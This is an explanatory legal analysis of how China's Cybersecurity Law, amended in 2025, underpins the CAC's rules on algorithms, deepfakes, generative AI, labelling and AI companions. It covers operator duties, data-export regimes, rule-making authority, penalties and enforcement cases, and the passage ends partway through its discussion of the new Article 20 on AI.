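# China's Cybersecurity Law as the legal base for its AI regulations

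## What does the Cybersecurity Law require, and of whom?

China's Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) is the country's general statute on computer networks. It covers the protection of networks against attack, the information people publish on them and the data companies gather through them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws between the full legislature's yearly sessions, adopted it on 7 November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. The Standing Committee amended it for the first time on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), calls it the core legislation of the country's cybersecurity framework.

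The 2016 text did not mention artificial intelligence, and the amendment added a single article on it, Article 20. China has no comprehensive AI statute. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and AI labels to implement the Cybersecurity Law and a few other statutes. The Cybersecurity Law can serve as a basis for these rules because nearly every AI service reaches its users through a network, which makes the company that runs it a "network operator", the main group on which the law imposes duties.

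Article 78 (2016 Article 76) defines network operators as owners of networks, network managers and providers of network services, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A network is a system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information under certain rules and procedures. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't require that the public have access. Read literally, it covers two computers and a router in a dentist's office, as well as a computing cluster on which a company trains a model that no outsider ever uses. A chatbot company that rents all its servers still provides a network service, and the cloud company that rents them out is also an operator. The definition doesn't depend on what a model can do, so an AI developer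 owes the law's duties as a network operator, on the same terms as a bank or a video site.

### Drafting and foreign objections

The Standing Committee read the bill in June 2015, June 2016 and autumn 2016, as 朱 and 李 (2016) reported for the state news agency Xinhua. It passed the law by 154 votes to 0, with 1 abstention, according to the legislative records in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

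Drafts of the Cybersecurity Law differed on which systems count as critical information infrastructure, the class that carries the heaviest duties. The first draft included the networks of service providers with "massive numbers of users," according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (First Draft)* (2015), an English translation by a group led by Jeremy Daum. DigiChina, a project now at Stanford, republished it from the website China Law Translate. The second draft, in DigiChina's annotated version, dropped that category and every named sector, and defined the class only by how much harm a failure would do. The final law restored a list of sectors but left out user numbers. If the first draft's wording had survived, operators of the most popular chatbots would probably have the same duties as power grid operators.

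The clause on keeping data in China became stricter in the final text. The second draft narrowed "important data" to "important business data", but the final text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), has no such limit. The first draft also let operators store data abroad after a security assessment, whereas the adopted law only lets them provide data to someone abroad.

Foreign companies had objected before the final reading. In the US-China Business Council's *Letter to Premier Li* (2016), 46 business associations from several continents said that data residency rules would not improve security and would keep both foreign and Chinese companies out of markets. They argued that security reviews of technology products could be technical barriers to trade under World Trade Organization rules. They also feared that requirements to retain data, share it and help the police would weaken technical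 protections and expose citizens' personal information to malicious actors.

China's Foreign Ministry answered within a week (Fortune, 2016). It promised equal treatment and said companies could send data abroad if their business required it and the data had passed a security evaluation. It said of help for the police, "All countries do this". After the law passed, Zhao Zeliang, then head of cybersecurity at the CAC, denied that the article on reviews was a trade barrier or would block foreign products (China Daily, *Cybersecurity Law to 'protect interests'*, 2016). Zimmerman (2016), then chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, called the law a step backwards for innovation and said the government had ignored most of the chambers' suggestions.

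Beijing had the stronger argument on discrimination, at least on paper, because the duties apply to operators in China regardless of who owns them. But the final law kept the provisions that the associations disliked. WilmerHale's *China's Cybersecurity Law Imposes New Requirements on Doing Business in China* (2016) found the final text largely consistent with the drafts. The harm from the reviews and the export clause would depend on rules that the CAC had not yet written.

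### What every network operator must do

The main duties, with their present and former article numbers, are these.

| Duty | Who owes it | Current article | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme | All network operators | 23 | 21 |
| Fixing and reporting product flaws | Providers of network products and services | 24 | 22 |
| Checking users' real identity | Operators that offer access, publishing or messaging | 26 | 24 |
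| Protecting personal information | Network operators; the ban on theft and illegal sale binds everyone | 42–46 | 40–44 |
| Stopping and reporting banned content | All network operators | 49, with 13 | 47, with 12 |
| Special protection of critical information infrastructure | Its operators | 33, 36 | 31, 34 |
| Cybersecurity review of purchases | Operators of critical information infrastructure | 37 | 35 |
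| Local storage and assessed exports of data | Operators of critical information infrastructure | 39 | 37 |

English versions of the amended law can contain wrong article numbers. In CSET's version, Article 36 refers to Article 21, which now concerns publicity campaigns. The Chinese text refers to Article 23, as does the machine translation in NIAID's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. CSET also numbers the definitions as Article 76, but they should be Article 78 because the amending decision moved the preceding article from 75 to 77. CISTEC's *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), an analysis from a Japanese export-control body, also gives 78.

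Article 23 requires operators to protect their systems under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which ranks networks from 1 to 5 by the harm a successful attack would do. CSET's notes describe the ranks.

| What the attack harms | Harm | Severe harm | Exceptionally severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

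Article 23 requires every operator to have internal security rules and a named person in charge, defend against viruses and intrusions, and keep network logs for at least six months. Operators must also take measures such as classifying data, backing up important data and using encryption. National standards, rather than the article itself, vary these duties by a system's rank. The ranking scheme predates the law. Under measures that the Ministry of Public Security and three other agencies issued in 2007, an operator ranks its own system and, from level 2 upwards, files the ranking with the police. So an AI company's first dealings under Article 23 may well be with the police rather than the CAC.

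Article 24 bars providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs and requires them to keep up security maintenance for as long as the rules or the contract demand. When they find a flaw, they must act at once, tell users and report it to the authorities. In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules that give a product's provider two days from discovery to send the details to a platform run by the industry ministry. The rules also restrict publication of a flaw before a fix exists and forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. The state can therefore learn of unpatched flaws in foreign and Chinese software before the public does. The associations' concern in 2016 about exposing systems applies more to these reporting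 rules than to anything in the law itself.

Under Article 26, operators may not provide network access, domain names, telephone lines, publishing or messaging services to a user who withholds their real identity. The first two drafts of the law did not cover messaging. In practice, a mobile number is often enough to verify identity, since carriers check identity documents when they sell one.

Article 30 (2016 Article 28) requires operators to give "technical support and assistance" to public security and national security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crime in accordance with law. The article doesn't mention source code or encryption, which foreign companies feared most, but it doesn't rule out demands for either.

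Articles 42 to 46 deal with personal information, which means any information that, alone or combined with other information, can identify a person. Operators must publish their rules for collecting it, state the purpose, method and scope, and obtain consent. They may not collect personal information unrelated to their service. They also need consent to pass personal information on, unless they have irreversibly removed whatever identifies the person. After a leak, they must inform users and the authorities. Individuals can demand that an operator correct errors and delete information it has collected or used unlawfully.

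The cyberspace authorities recently applied these rules to an app with an AI feature. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) describes a Beijing company whose app, while running in the background, recorded which other apps its users installed and removed. When users uploaded AI avatars, the app also used a storage permission it did not need. The authorities found that the company had gone beyond the minimum its purpose required, in breach of both the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and their reasoning did not visibly depend on the use of AI. They warned and fined the company and ordered it to correct the fault.

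For the later AI rules, the duty with the most weight is in Article 49. Operators must manage the information that their users publish. When they discover information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, they must stop its transmission, remove it or otherwise deal with it, prevent its spread, keep records and report to the authorities. Article 13 supplies much of the list of what is forbidden:

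- incitement to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country
- advocacy of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination
- violent, obscene or pornographic information
- false information that disrupts the economic or social order
- infringements of other people's reputation, privacy or intellectual property

As written, the duty to remove a banned post applies only once the operator discovers it, but regulators expect more. The legal commentator 方, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, describes a sequence in which users may not publish such material, platforms monitor for it in real time and the authorities step in to correct violations. 方 considers the Cybersecurity Law the main upper-level law (上位法) for China's content rules, meaning the higher-ranking law that lower rules cite as their basis and may not contradict. Article 49 covers what users publish,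 but a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model, so the CAC's later rules had to assign responsibility for such answers.

Under Article 52 (2016 Article 50), the CAC and other departments can order an operator to remove the material without waiting for the operator to find it. If the material comes from abroad, they can have it blocked, even when the service carrying it has no presence in China.

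### Critical information infrastructure

Operators of critical information infrastructure have heavier duties. Article 33 covers telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, along with any other system whose damage, failure or data loss could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The article leaves the exact scope to the State Council, China's cabinet, which did not define it until 2021.

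Under the State Council's Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure, in force since 1 September 2021, the authority in charge of each sector writes criteria for what counts as critical, identifies the systems that meet them and notifies the operators. It must consider how much the sector's core business depends on a system, how much harm the system's failure would do and how other sectors would be affected. The authorities publish no full list of designated systems, so an outsider generally cannot tell whether a given AI company operates one. Operators of designated systems must set up a dedicated security body, vet people in key posts, test their networks at least once a year and run emergency drills.

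These rules can also affect an AI company as a seller. Article 37 requires a cybersecurity review, organised by the CAC with other departments, when an operator of critical information infrastructure buys network products or services that may affect national security. This could include a bank's purchase of an AI model or the chips to run one. Under the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since June 2020, reviewers must consider whether a product could let someone control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether supply might stop for political, diplomatic or trade reasons. A revision in force since February 2022 extended reviews to platform companies whose data processing could affect national security, after the CAC had opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi.

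The case of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, shows how much business a review can put at risk. On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced a review of the products Micron sold in China, and on 21 May it announced that they had failed. The CAC said the products had relatively serious security problems and posed a major risk to the supply chain of critical information infrastructure, so operators of that infrastructure had to stop buying them. It published no technical findings. Micron could still sell to other customers, but in June it estimated that about half of its revenue from customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong was at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

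Zhao's 2016 assurance holds in the narrow sense that China did not shut Micron out of its whole market. But the decision came seven months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much the decision was due to a technical flaw and how much to the trade dispute. That uncertainty is a burden for foreign suppliers of AI chips or models.

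Article 39, the data localisation clause, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store in mainland China the personal information and important data that they collect or generate there. They may provide such data abroad only if business needs make it truly necessary, and only after a security assessment. The law does not define "important data". The duty applies only to this class of operator, which made the clause narrower than some critics had feared. In April 2017 the CAC published draft measures that would have extended the duty to every network operator, but it never finalised them. Wider controls on data exports came only with later statutes.

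### The data laws of 2021

Two statutes added to the Cybersecurity Law's data rules in 2021. The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September, as Mark and Chang (2026) note in *Strictest Amendment to China’s Cybersecurity Law In Effect*, and the Personal Information Protection Law followed on 1 November. The Data Security Law set up a system for classifying data by importance. It left exports of important data by operators of critical information infrastructure under the Cybersecurity Law and put other companies' exports of such data under CAC rules. The Personal Information Protection Law gave companies grounds other than consent for using personal information, such as the performance of a contract or a legal duty. It also set out three main routes for sending personal information abroad, which are a CAC security assessment, certification by a professional body, or a standard contract with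 the recipient.

This left overlapping provisions. Article 43 of the Cybersecurity Law still requires consent and does not mention the other grounds. Chinese law generally favours the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes, so the wider grounds in the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law should prevail. The 2025 amendment helps but does not quite remove the overlap. A new paragraph in Article 42 requires operators that handle personal information to comply with the Cybersecurity Law, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* compares the old and new wording). For the main breaches of the personal information and export provisions, including Article 39, Article 71 now refers to other laws and regulations for the penalty. The State Council's network data regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*), in force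 since January 2025, cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their basis.

The export rules tightened in 2022 and eased in 2024. Under CAC measures in force from September 2022, a company that handled the personal information of more than a million people needed a security assessment before exporting any of it. So did a company that had exported the personal information of 100,000 people, or sensitive information on 10,000, since the start of the previous year. In March 2024 the CAC exempted many routine transfers, including those needed for cross-border purchases, hotel bookings and managing staff abroad. An ordinary company that has exported non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people since 1 January of the current year now needs no security assessment, standard contract or certification. If it has exported such information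 on between 100,000 and a million people, it needs either a standard contract or certification. Companies also no longer have to treat data as "important" for export purposes unless an authority has notified them or publicly declared that it is. Operators of critical information infrastructure benefited least, because outside the exempt transactions they still need an assessment to export any personal information.

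## How do China's AI rules draw their authority and penalties from the law?

China's AI rules rank low in its legal order. Statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law rank directly below the constitution, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then departmental rules (部门规章), the binding rules that ministries and similar bodies issue. Most of the CAC's AI rules are departmental rules, but two rank even lower.

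Article 91 of the Legislation Law, as translated in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), requires departmental rules to implement laws or the State Council's regulations, decisions or orders. Without a basis in one of these, a rule may not reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or increase the powers of the department that issues it. A CAC rule that makes companies file details of their algorithms therefore needs such a basis. Article 1 of each rule names the texts the CAC relies on.

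A second statute, the NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)*, limits the penalties that departmental rules can set. Under Article 13, if a law or State Council regulation already punishes some conduct, a departmental rule may only add detail within the kinds and range of penalty already set. If no such law or regulation exists, the rule may introduce warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A State Council notice of 15 November 2021 caps those fines at RMB 100,000 (about US$15,000), or RMB 200,000 where a violation affects life, health or financial security and causes harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval.

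Citing the Cybersecurity Law gives the CAC a legal basis for new duties and lets it impose heavier penalties than it could create itself. In July 2022, for example, it fined Didi US$1.2 billion for violating the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The last allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover, which is why the CAC usually cites the three laws together. When one act breaches several provisions, Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine, under the provision that sets the highest.

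### The CAC's power to make rules

The CAC's standing is less certain than a ministry's. Its predecessor began in May 2011 as an office within the State Council's information office, which is the state name of a Communist Party propaganda body. In August 2014 the State Council's one-sentence *Notice on Authorizing the Cyberspace Administration of China to Take Charge* (2014) authorised the reorganised CAC to manage internet content nationwide and enforce the rules on it. The Cybersecurity Law then reinforced that decision by treating undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023).

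Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, writes in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that since 2018 the State Council has listed the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as one institution with two names, directly under the Party's Central Committee. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission. The CAC therefore appears to be a Party office even when it issues rules and fines under its state name.

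Horsley thought the CAC had clear power to make rules only on online content and data exports. The 2014 notice gives it power over content, and Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to write the measures for assessing data exports with State Council departments. The law has no similar instruction on algorithms or chatbots. Article 62 of the Personal Information Protection Law comes closer. It requires the CAC to coordinate special rules on personal information in AI and other new technologies, but personal information is only one part of what the AI rules regulate.

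A change to the Legislation Law in March 2023 weakened this objection. Article 91 now allows "bodies prescribed by law", as well as ministries and agencies under the State Council, to issue departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) cites the State Cryptography Administration, another Party body with a nominal state identity, as an example, and argues that the change also makes such bodies subject to the Legislation Law's limits. The same reasoning would apply to the CAC, although the Cybersecurity Law does not expressly give it a general power to make rules.

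The CAC also rarely acts alone. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, shows that it issued the drafts of the algorithm and deep synthesis rules by itself, but ministries signed the final versions. Article 92 of the Legislation Law requires a joint rule or a State Council regulation when a matter falls to more than one department. The ministries' signatures also help the CAC, because the rules then don't depend on its authority alone.

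It is less clear how a company could challenge the CAC. In 2019 a court held that Harbin's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ that people could sue. In a Shanghai case the next year, the city's office apparently did not contest being a defendant. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC. A later DigiChina analysis concluded that the CAC, as a Party body, does not appear to be technically bound by the Administrative Penalty Law except where it chooses to adopt the law's requirements.

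In practice the CAC has adopted many of them. Its first enforcement procedures took effect on the same day as the Cybersecurity Law and cited both that law and the Administrative Penalty Law, as the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) noted. These procedures covered only online content. In June 2023 the CAC replaced them with procedures that also cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

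### The six sets of rules

The oldest of the rules, issued by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security in November 2018, covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as forums, group chats and live streams. Before launch, the operator must carry out a security assessment of the service, or hire someone to do it, and send the report to the cyberspace authorities and the police. Much of the assessment concerns duties under the Cybersecurity Law, including real-name checks, logs and the handling of banned content. The later AI rules extended this assessment to algorithms and chatbots.

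The table sets out what each text cites, adds and punishes. "Higher law" means statutes and State Council regulations.

| Rules and date in force | Named in Article 1 | Main additions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service security assessment provisions, 30 November 2018 | Cybersecurity Law; regulations of 1997 and 2000 on internet security and information services | Assessment and report before launch | No fine of their own; the authorities can warn the public about a service that refuses assessment |
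| Algorithm recommendation provisions, 1 March 2022 | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law; the regulation of 2000 | Filing of algorithms; an off switch for personalised recommendations; limits on price discrimination | Higher law first; otherwise, for many duties, warnings and fines of RMB 10,000–100,000 |
| Deep synthesis provisions, 10 January 2023 | The same four | Review of users' inputs and the service's outputs; labels; real-name checks for publishing | Higher law only |
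| Generative AI Measures, 15 August 2023 | The three laws; Law on Scientific and Technological Progress | Responsibility for a model's output; training-data quality | Higher law first; otherwise warnings, correction orders and suspension, but no fine |
| Labelling Measures, 1 September 2025 | Cybersecurity Law; the algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules | Visible labels and marks in file metadata | Higher law and departmental rules |
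| Human-like interaction measures, 15 July 2026 | The three laws; State Council regulations protecting minors online | Limits on emotional dependence; protection for minors; checks at set user numbers | Higher law first; otherwise warnings, suspension and fines of RMB 10,000–200,000 |

The 2018 provisions and the Labelling Measures count as normative documents (规范性文件), which rank below departmental rules. Under Article 96 of the Legislation Law, the head of a department promulgates a departmental rule by signed order, and the CAC did not issue these two texts that way. Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law forbids normative documents to create any penalty, so a company that omits a label can be punished only under some other text.

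### Strong and weak links to the law

The link is strongest where an AI rule restates a duty from the Cybersecurity Law for a new kind of service. The deep synthesis provisions, for example, require real names, as Article 26 of the law already does for publishing services. The duty to remove banned content also carries over. The Cybersecurity Law put the duty to act on such content into a general statute on networks, but the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services already listed banned content. 方, the commentator who called the law the main upper-level law for content rules, therefore goes too far in a September 2026 article that describes it as the earliest legal basis for managing online content.

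The Generative AI Measures extend that duty from users' posts to a chatbot's own answers. As translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. A court or official could trace most of Article 14 back to the Cybersecurity Law fairly easily, because the law also requires dealing with banned material, although it has no counterpart to the retraining requirement.

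Other duties have little basis in the Cybersecurity Law. The 2016 text did not mention algorithm filing. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of the rules, that the duty to file covers recommendation services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and that in deep synthesis it also covers the companies that supply the technology. The Cybersecurity Law also contains nothing on the quality of training data. Article 7 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to take effective measures to make such data more accurate, objective and diverse. Data protection law helps where the data includes personal information, but a lawful dataset can still be inaccurate or narrow.

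The CAC can cite Article 10 of the Cybersecurity Law (2016 Article 9), a general provision that requires network operators to respect social morality, meet their security obligations, accept supervision and bear social responsibility. Since January 2026 it can also cite the law's article on AI. The 2014 notice may help too, because Article 91 of the Legislation Law accepts State Council decisions and orders as a basis for rules. The notice supports labelling duties fairly well, since labels concern content, but its support for duties on training data quality is weaker. If the general clauses were enough for every such duty, however, Article 91 would hardly restrain the CAC.

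Of China's AI rules, the human-like interaction measures are the least closely tied to the Cybersecurity Law. They cover services, such as AI companions, that simulate a person's character and manner to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must remind dependent users of the time after every two consecutive hours of use. They must also submit a security assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

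陈 (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, explains why existing content rules were not enough. A series of messages from an AI companion may manipulate the user even if each message is lawful, and a duty to find and delete banned posts cannot address that. 陈 sees China's AI rules progressing from data, algorithms and networks to content, and then to relationships between people and machines. By the last stage, the Cybersecurity Law's duties on networks and published information offer little specific support.

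The CAC's December 2025 draft of these measures cited eight laws and regulations, including the Civil Code. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, commented that without a statute on AI, the regulators had to borrow from other basic laws. Article 1 of the final text cites only four, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The list is open-ended, so shortening it probably has little legal effect.

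The measures also bring back fines that the CAC creates itself, at exactly the State Council's ceilings, where other laws set no penalty. But as worded, Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law lets departmental rules create fines only where no law or regulation has been enacted. State Council regulations may add a penalty to a law that lacks one, but the article gives departmental rules no such power. The CAC therefore has to rely on the Cybersecurity Law for its authority while maintaining, to justify its own fines, that no higher law governs the conduct.

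Companies have little chance to challenge rules with a weak legal basis. The State Council can change or annul an inappropriate departmental rule, and departments must file new rules with it within 30 days. Chinese courts cannot strike down departmental rules. A company suing over a penalty can ask the court to examine a normative document such as the Labelling Measures, but only if the court accepts the cyberspace office as a defendant.

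### Real names and fines in the generative AI rules

When regulators drop a duty from a rule, much can depend on the higher law, as the Generative AI Measures show. The CAC's April 2023 draft told providers to require users' real identities, in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law, and allowed fines of up to RMB 100,000. The final text, issued that July, contains neither provision, as the Library of Congress reported at the time. In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, Brussee describes the change as a drastic regulatory U-turn that followed public consultation.

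Deleting the real-name requirement changed less than it seemed to, because Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law still applies to publishing and messaging, and no departmental rule can cancel it. If a chatbot app lets users post generated pictures to a public feed, the provider must verify their identities. The deep synthesis provisions separately forbid providers from offering publishing services to unverified users. It is less clear whether these rules cover a chatbot that only answers one person's questions, because its user publishes nothing and sends no messages to anyone else. The deletion may have removed a real obligation for such services.

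The effect on fines also depends on which duty a provider breaches. Article 21 of the final Measures refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law and the other statutes. The 2016 law already set fines of RMB 50,000 to 500,000, well above the draft's maximum, for providers that refuse to correct real-name failures or whose failures are serious. If a provider neglects the quality of its training data, the authorities can warn it, criticise it publicly or order corrections, but they cannot fine it under the Measures unless it also breaks a law in an area such as personal information or copyright.

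They can, however, order it to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the fault or the circumstances are serious. A month's suspension could easily cost a chatbot company more than RMB 100,000. The power to suspend is hard to reconcile with the Administrative Penalty Law. Article 9 counts an order to suspend business as a penalty, but Article 13 does not include it among the penalties that a departmental rule may create. The CAC could argue that suspension only stops a continuing risk and is not a punishment, but the State Council's 2021 notice warns departments against creating penalties under the name of other administrative measures.

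### The cases of September 2026

On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Two involved AI rules.

In Sichuan, a company offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat. It did not add visible labels to its output or identifying marks to the files' metadata, and it had not met the security assessment requirements. The authorities ordered the mini-program to be taken offline. In Jiangsu, a company resold access to several large models through two websites and had skipped the security assessment. The authorities warned it, ordered it to correct the fault and dealt strictly with the people responsible.

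The CAC cited the 2018 provisions in both cases. It also cited the deep synthesis provisions and the Labelling Measures in the Sichuan case, and the Generative AI Measures in the Jiangsu case. It did not name the Cybersecurity Law in either case, although each list ends with "and other provisions", which could include it.

The CAC did name the law in five cases of ordinary security failures, and four of those ended in fines. One of the fined companies, in Shanghai, had ignored a weak administrator password since 2020, until an attacker planted malicious code on its website. Another, in Anhui, left test data on a vulnerable system, and someone stole more than 2,400 internal documents from it. A Henan hospital was fined because it still had 700 security flaws after an order to fix its systems. A Guangdong company whose vehicle device sent personal information without encryption received only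 a warning.

The contrast fits the penalty clauses. Neither the Generative AI Measures nor the deep synthesis provisions sets its own fine, and the Jiangsu company received the kind of penalty that Article 21 of the Measures allows when higher law sets no penalty. The legal basis for the Sichuan order is less clear. It may have been Article 21 of the deep synthesis provisions, which lets the authorities require a suspension when a service poses a relatively large information security risk, but the CAC did not identify a basis.

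The regulator selected these ten cases for publicity, so they cannot show how it usually punishes AI companies. The harm also differed, as the Anhui company had lost documents while the CAC described only a risk from unsafe content in the two AI cases. The AI companies' penalties were not necessarily lighter, since losing a service may hurt a small company more than a fine, and the CAC gave no amounts for the fines. The cases do show that cyberspace offices will act on the AI rules without expressly naming the Cybersecurity Law. It remains unclear whether the law's heavier fines can apply to a missing label or a skipped assessment when nothing else has gone wrong.

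## Why was the law amended in 2025, and what changed?

The Cybersecurity Law's fines looked small almost as soon as the CAC began to impose them. On 11 August 2017, ten weeks after the law took effect, the CAC announced that it was investigating three social media platforms, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The CAC accused the platforms of spreading banned information or failing to manage what their users posted. On 25 September, its local offices in Beijing and Guangdong announced the penalties.

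The Beijing office had found pornography and material promoting ethnic hatred on the microblogging service Sina Weibo (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017), and pornographic, violent and terrorism-related content on the forum Baidu Tieba. The third company was Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. Xu (2017) reported in *Tencent, Sina, Baidu hit with fines* that Weibo and WeChat each received the maximum fine of RMB 500,000, then about US$76,000, and that the regulator did not disclose Baidu's fine. Weibo's annual revenue was US$656 million, according to Chin in *Correction to "China Fines Social-Media Giants for Hosting Banned Content"*, so the largest fine the law allowed for leaving banned content online equalled about an hour of its revenue.

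For poor security, ordinary network operators could be fined even less, at most RMB 100,000, while operators of critical information infrastructure could be fined up to RMB 1 million. In serious content cases, the authorities could also suspend a business or close its website. But they had no penalty between a trivial fine and a shutdown, and shutting down a service as large as WeChat would also have hurt its users.

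### The Didi fine

The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after regulators had warned it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company. On 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi RMB 8.026 billion, and fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, RMB 1 million each.

According to the CAC (translated by DigiChina), Didi committed 16 violations involving 64.7 billion items of personal information. It collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data, and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The CAC also found data handling that seriously affected national security, but it kept those findings secret.

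The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and both data statutes of 2021 but did not say which of them supported the amount. Judging by the maximum fines, it was probably the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 66 of that law, in DigiChina's translation, allows up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual revenue in grave cases. The Data Security Law's highest fine is RMB 10 million. For infringing personal information, the Cybersecurity Law then allowed a fine of up to ten times the unlawful gains, or up to RMB 1 million if there were none, and the CAC announced no figure for gains.

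Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, put the fine at about 4.6% of Didi's total 2021 revenue of RMB 173.8 billion. Global Times, a state newspaper, compared it with domestic revenue of RMB 160.5 billion. Five per cent of domestic revenue is RMB 8.025 billion, almost exactly the fine, so the CAC probably imposed the maximum and counted only domestic revenue. The executives' fines also matched the maximum for individuals in Article 66, which was ten times what the Cybersecurity Law allowed.

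In DigiChina's *Forum* (2022), the analyst Mingli Shi also traced the fine to the 5% clause. Shi objected that the CAC had applied laws retroactively, because it dated the violations from June 2015 and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in November 2021. The CAC would answer that the violations were still going on in 2022. Jamie Horsley pointed out that the CAC never explained how it calculated the fine, whereas the market regulator had published a detailed decision when it fined the e-commerce company Alibaba.

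The CAC opened a cybersecurity case against Didi but fined the company for privacy violations. If Didi had run insecure networks without mishandling personal information, the Cybersecurity Law would have capped the fine at RMB 100,000, or RMB 1 million if its systems counted as critical information infrastructure.

### From the 2022 draft to the final text

On 14 September 2022, less than two months after the Didi decision, the CAC published a draft amendment and invited comments until the end of the month. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, compared it with the 2016 text and found that it copied its maximum fine from the Personal Information Protection Law. In particularly serious cases of poor security or failure to deal with banned content, authorities could fine a company up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover and bar the people responsible from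 senior management.

The timing suggests that the Didi case influenced the draft, but the CAC also had another reason to revise the law. The two data statutes of 2021 set different penalties from the Cybersecurity Law for the same conduct, so the draft replaced several of the older law's penalties with references to the newer statutes.

The proposal then stalled for two and a half years. A second consultation ran from 28 March to 27 April 2025, according to NPC Observer's legislative history. The Standing Committee gave the bill its first reading at its 8–12 September session, then gave it a second reading and adopted the amendment at its 24–28 October session.

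By then the drafters had dropped the turnover formula and the ban on holding senior posts. The final maximum fine for a company is RMB 10 million, one-fifth of the fixed sum proposed in 2022 and about one eight-hundredth of Didi's fine. It equals the highest fine in the Data Security Law, so the drafters may have modelled it on that law instead of the Personal Information Protection Law.

The final text is stricter than the 2022 draft in one way. Under the draft, an operator that corrected a first, minor failure would have received only a warning and an order. The adopted law lets the authorities fine it immediately. This change probably matters more to small and medium-sized companies than the lower maximum fine, since they were unlikely to face a fine of 5% of turnover anyway.

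According to a summary by the research firm China Policy, Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, said the revision would respond to problems in regulatory practice, make selected changes and consolidate the rules on liability. The amendment also added a new Article 3, which places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

### What Article 20 says about AI

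The AI article was added late. The bill contained nothing on AI at its first reading in September 2025, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). On 24 October, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee reported that some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI. The committee proposed a new article, which the Standing Committee adopted four days later with small changes. In Geopolitechs' translation, the committee's version said the state would "innovate and enhance" the supervision of AI. The adopted text keeps the commitment to strengthen supervision but drops "innovate", and it promotes the "application" of AI as well as its healthy development.

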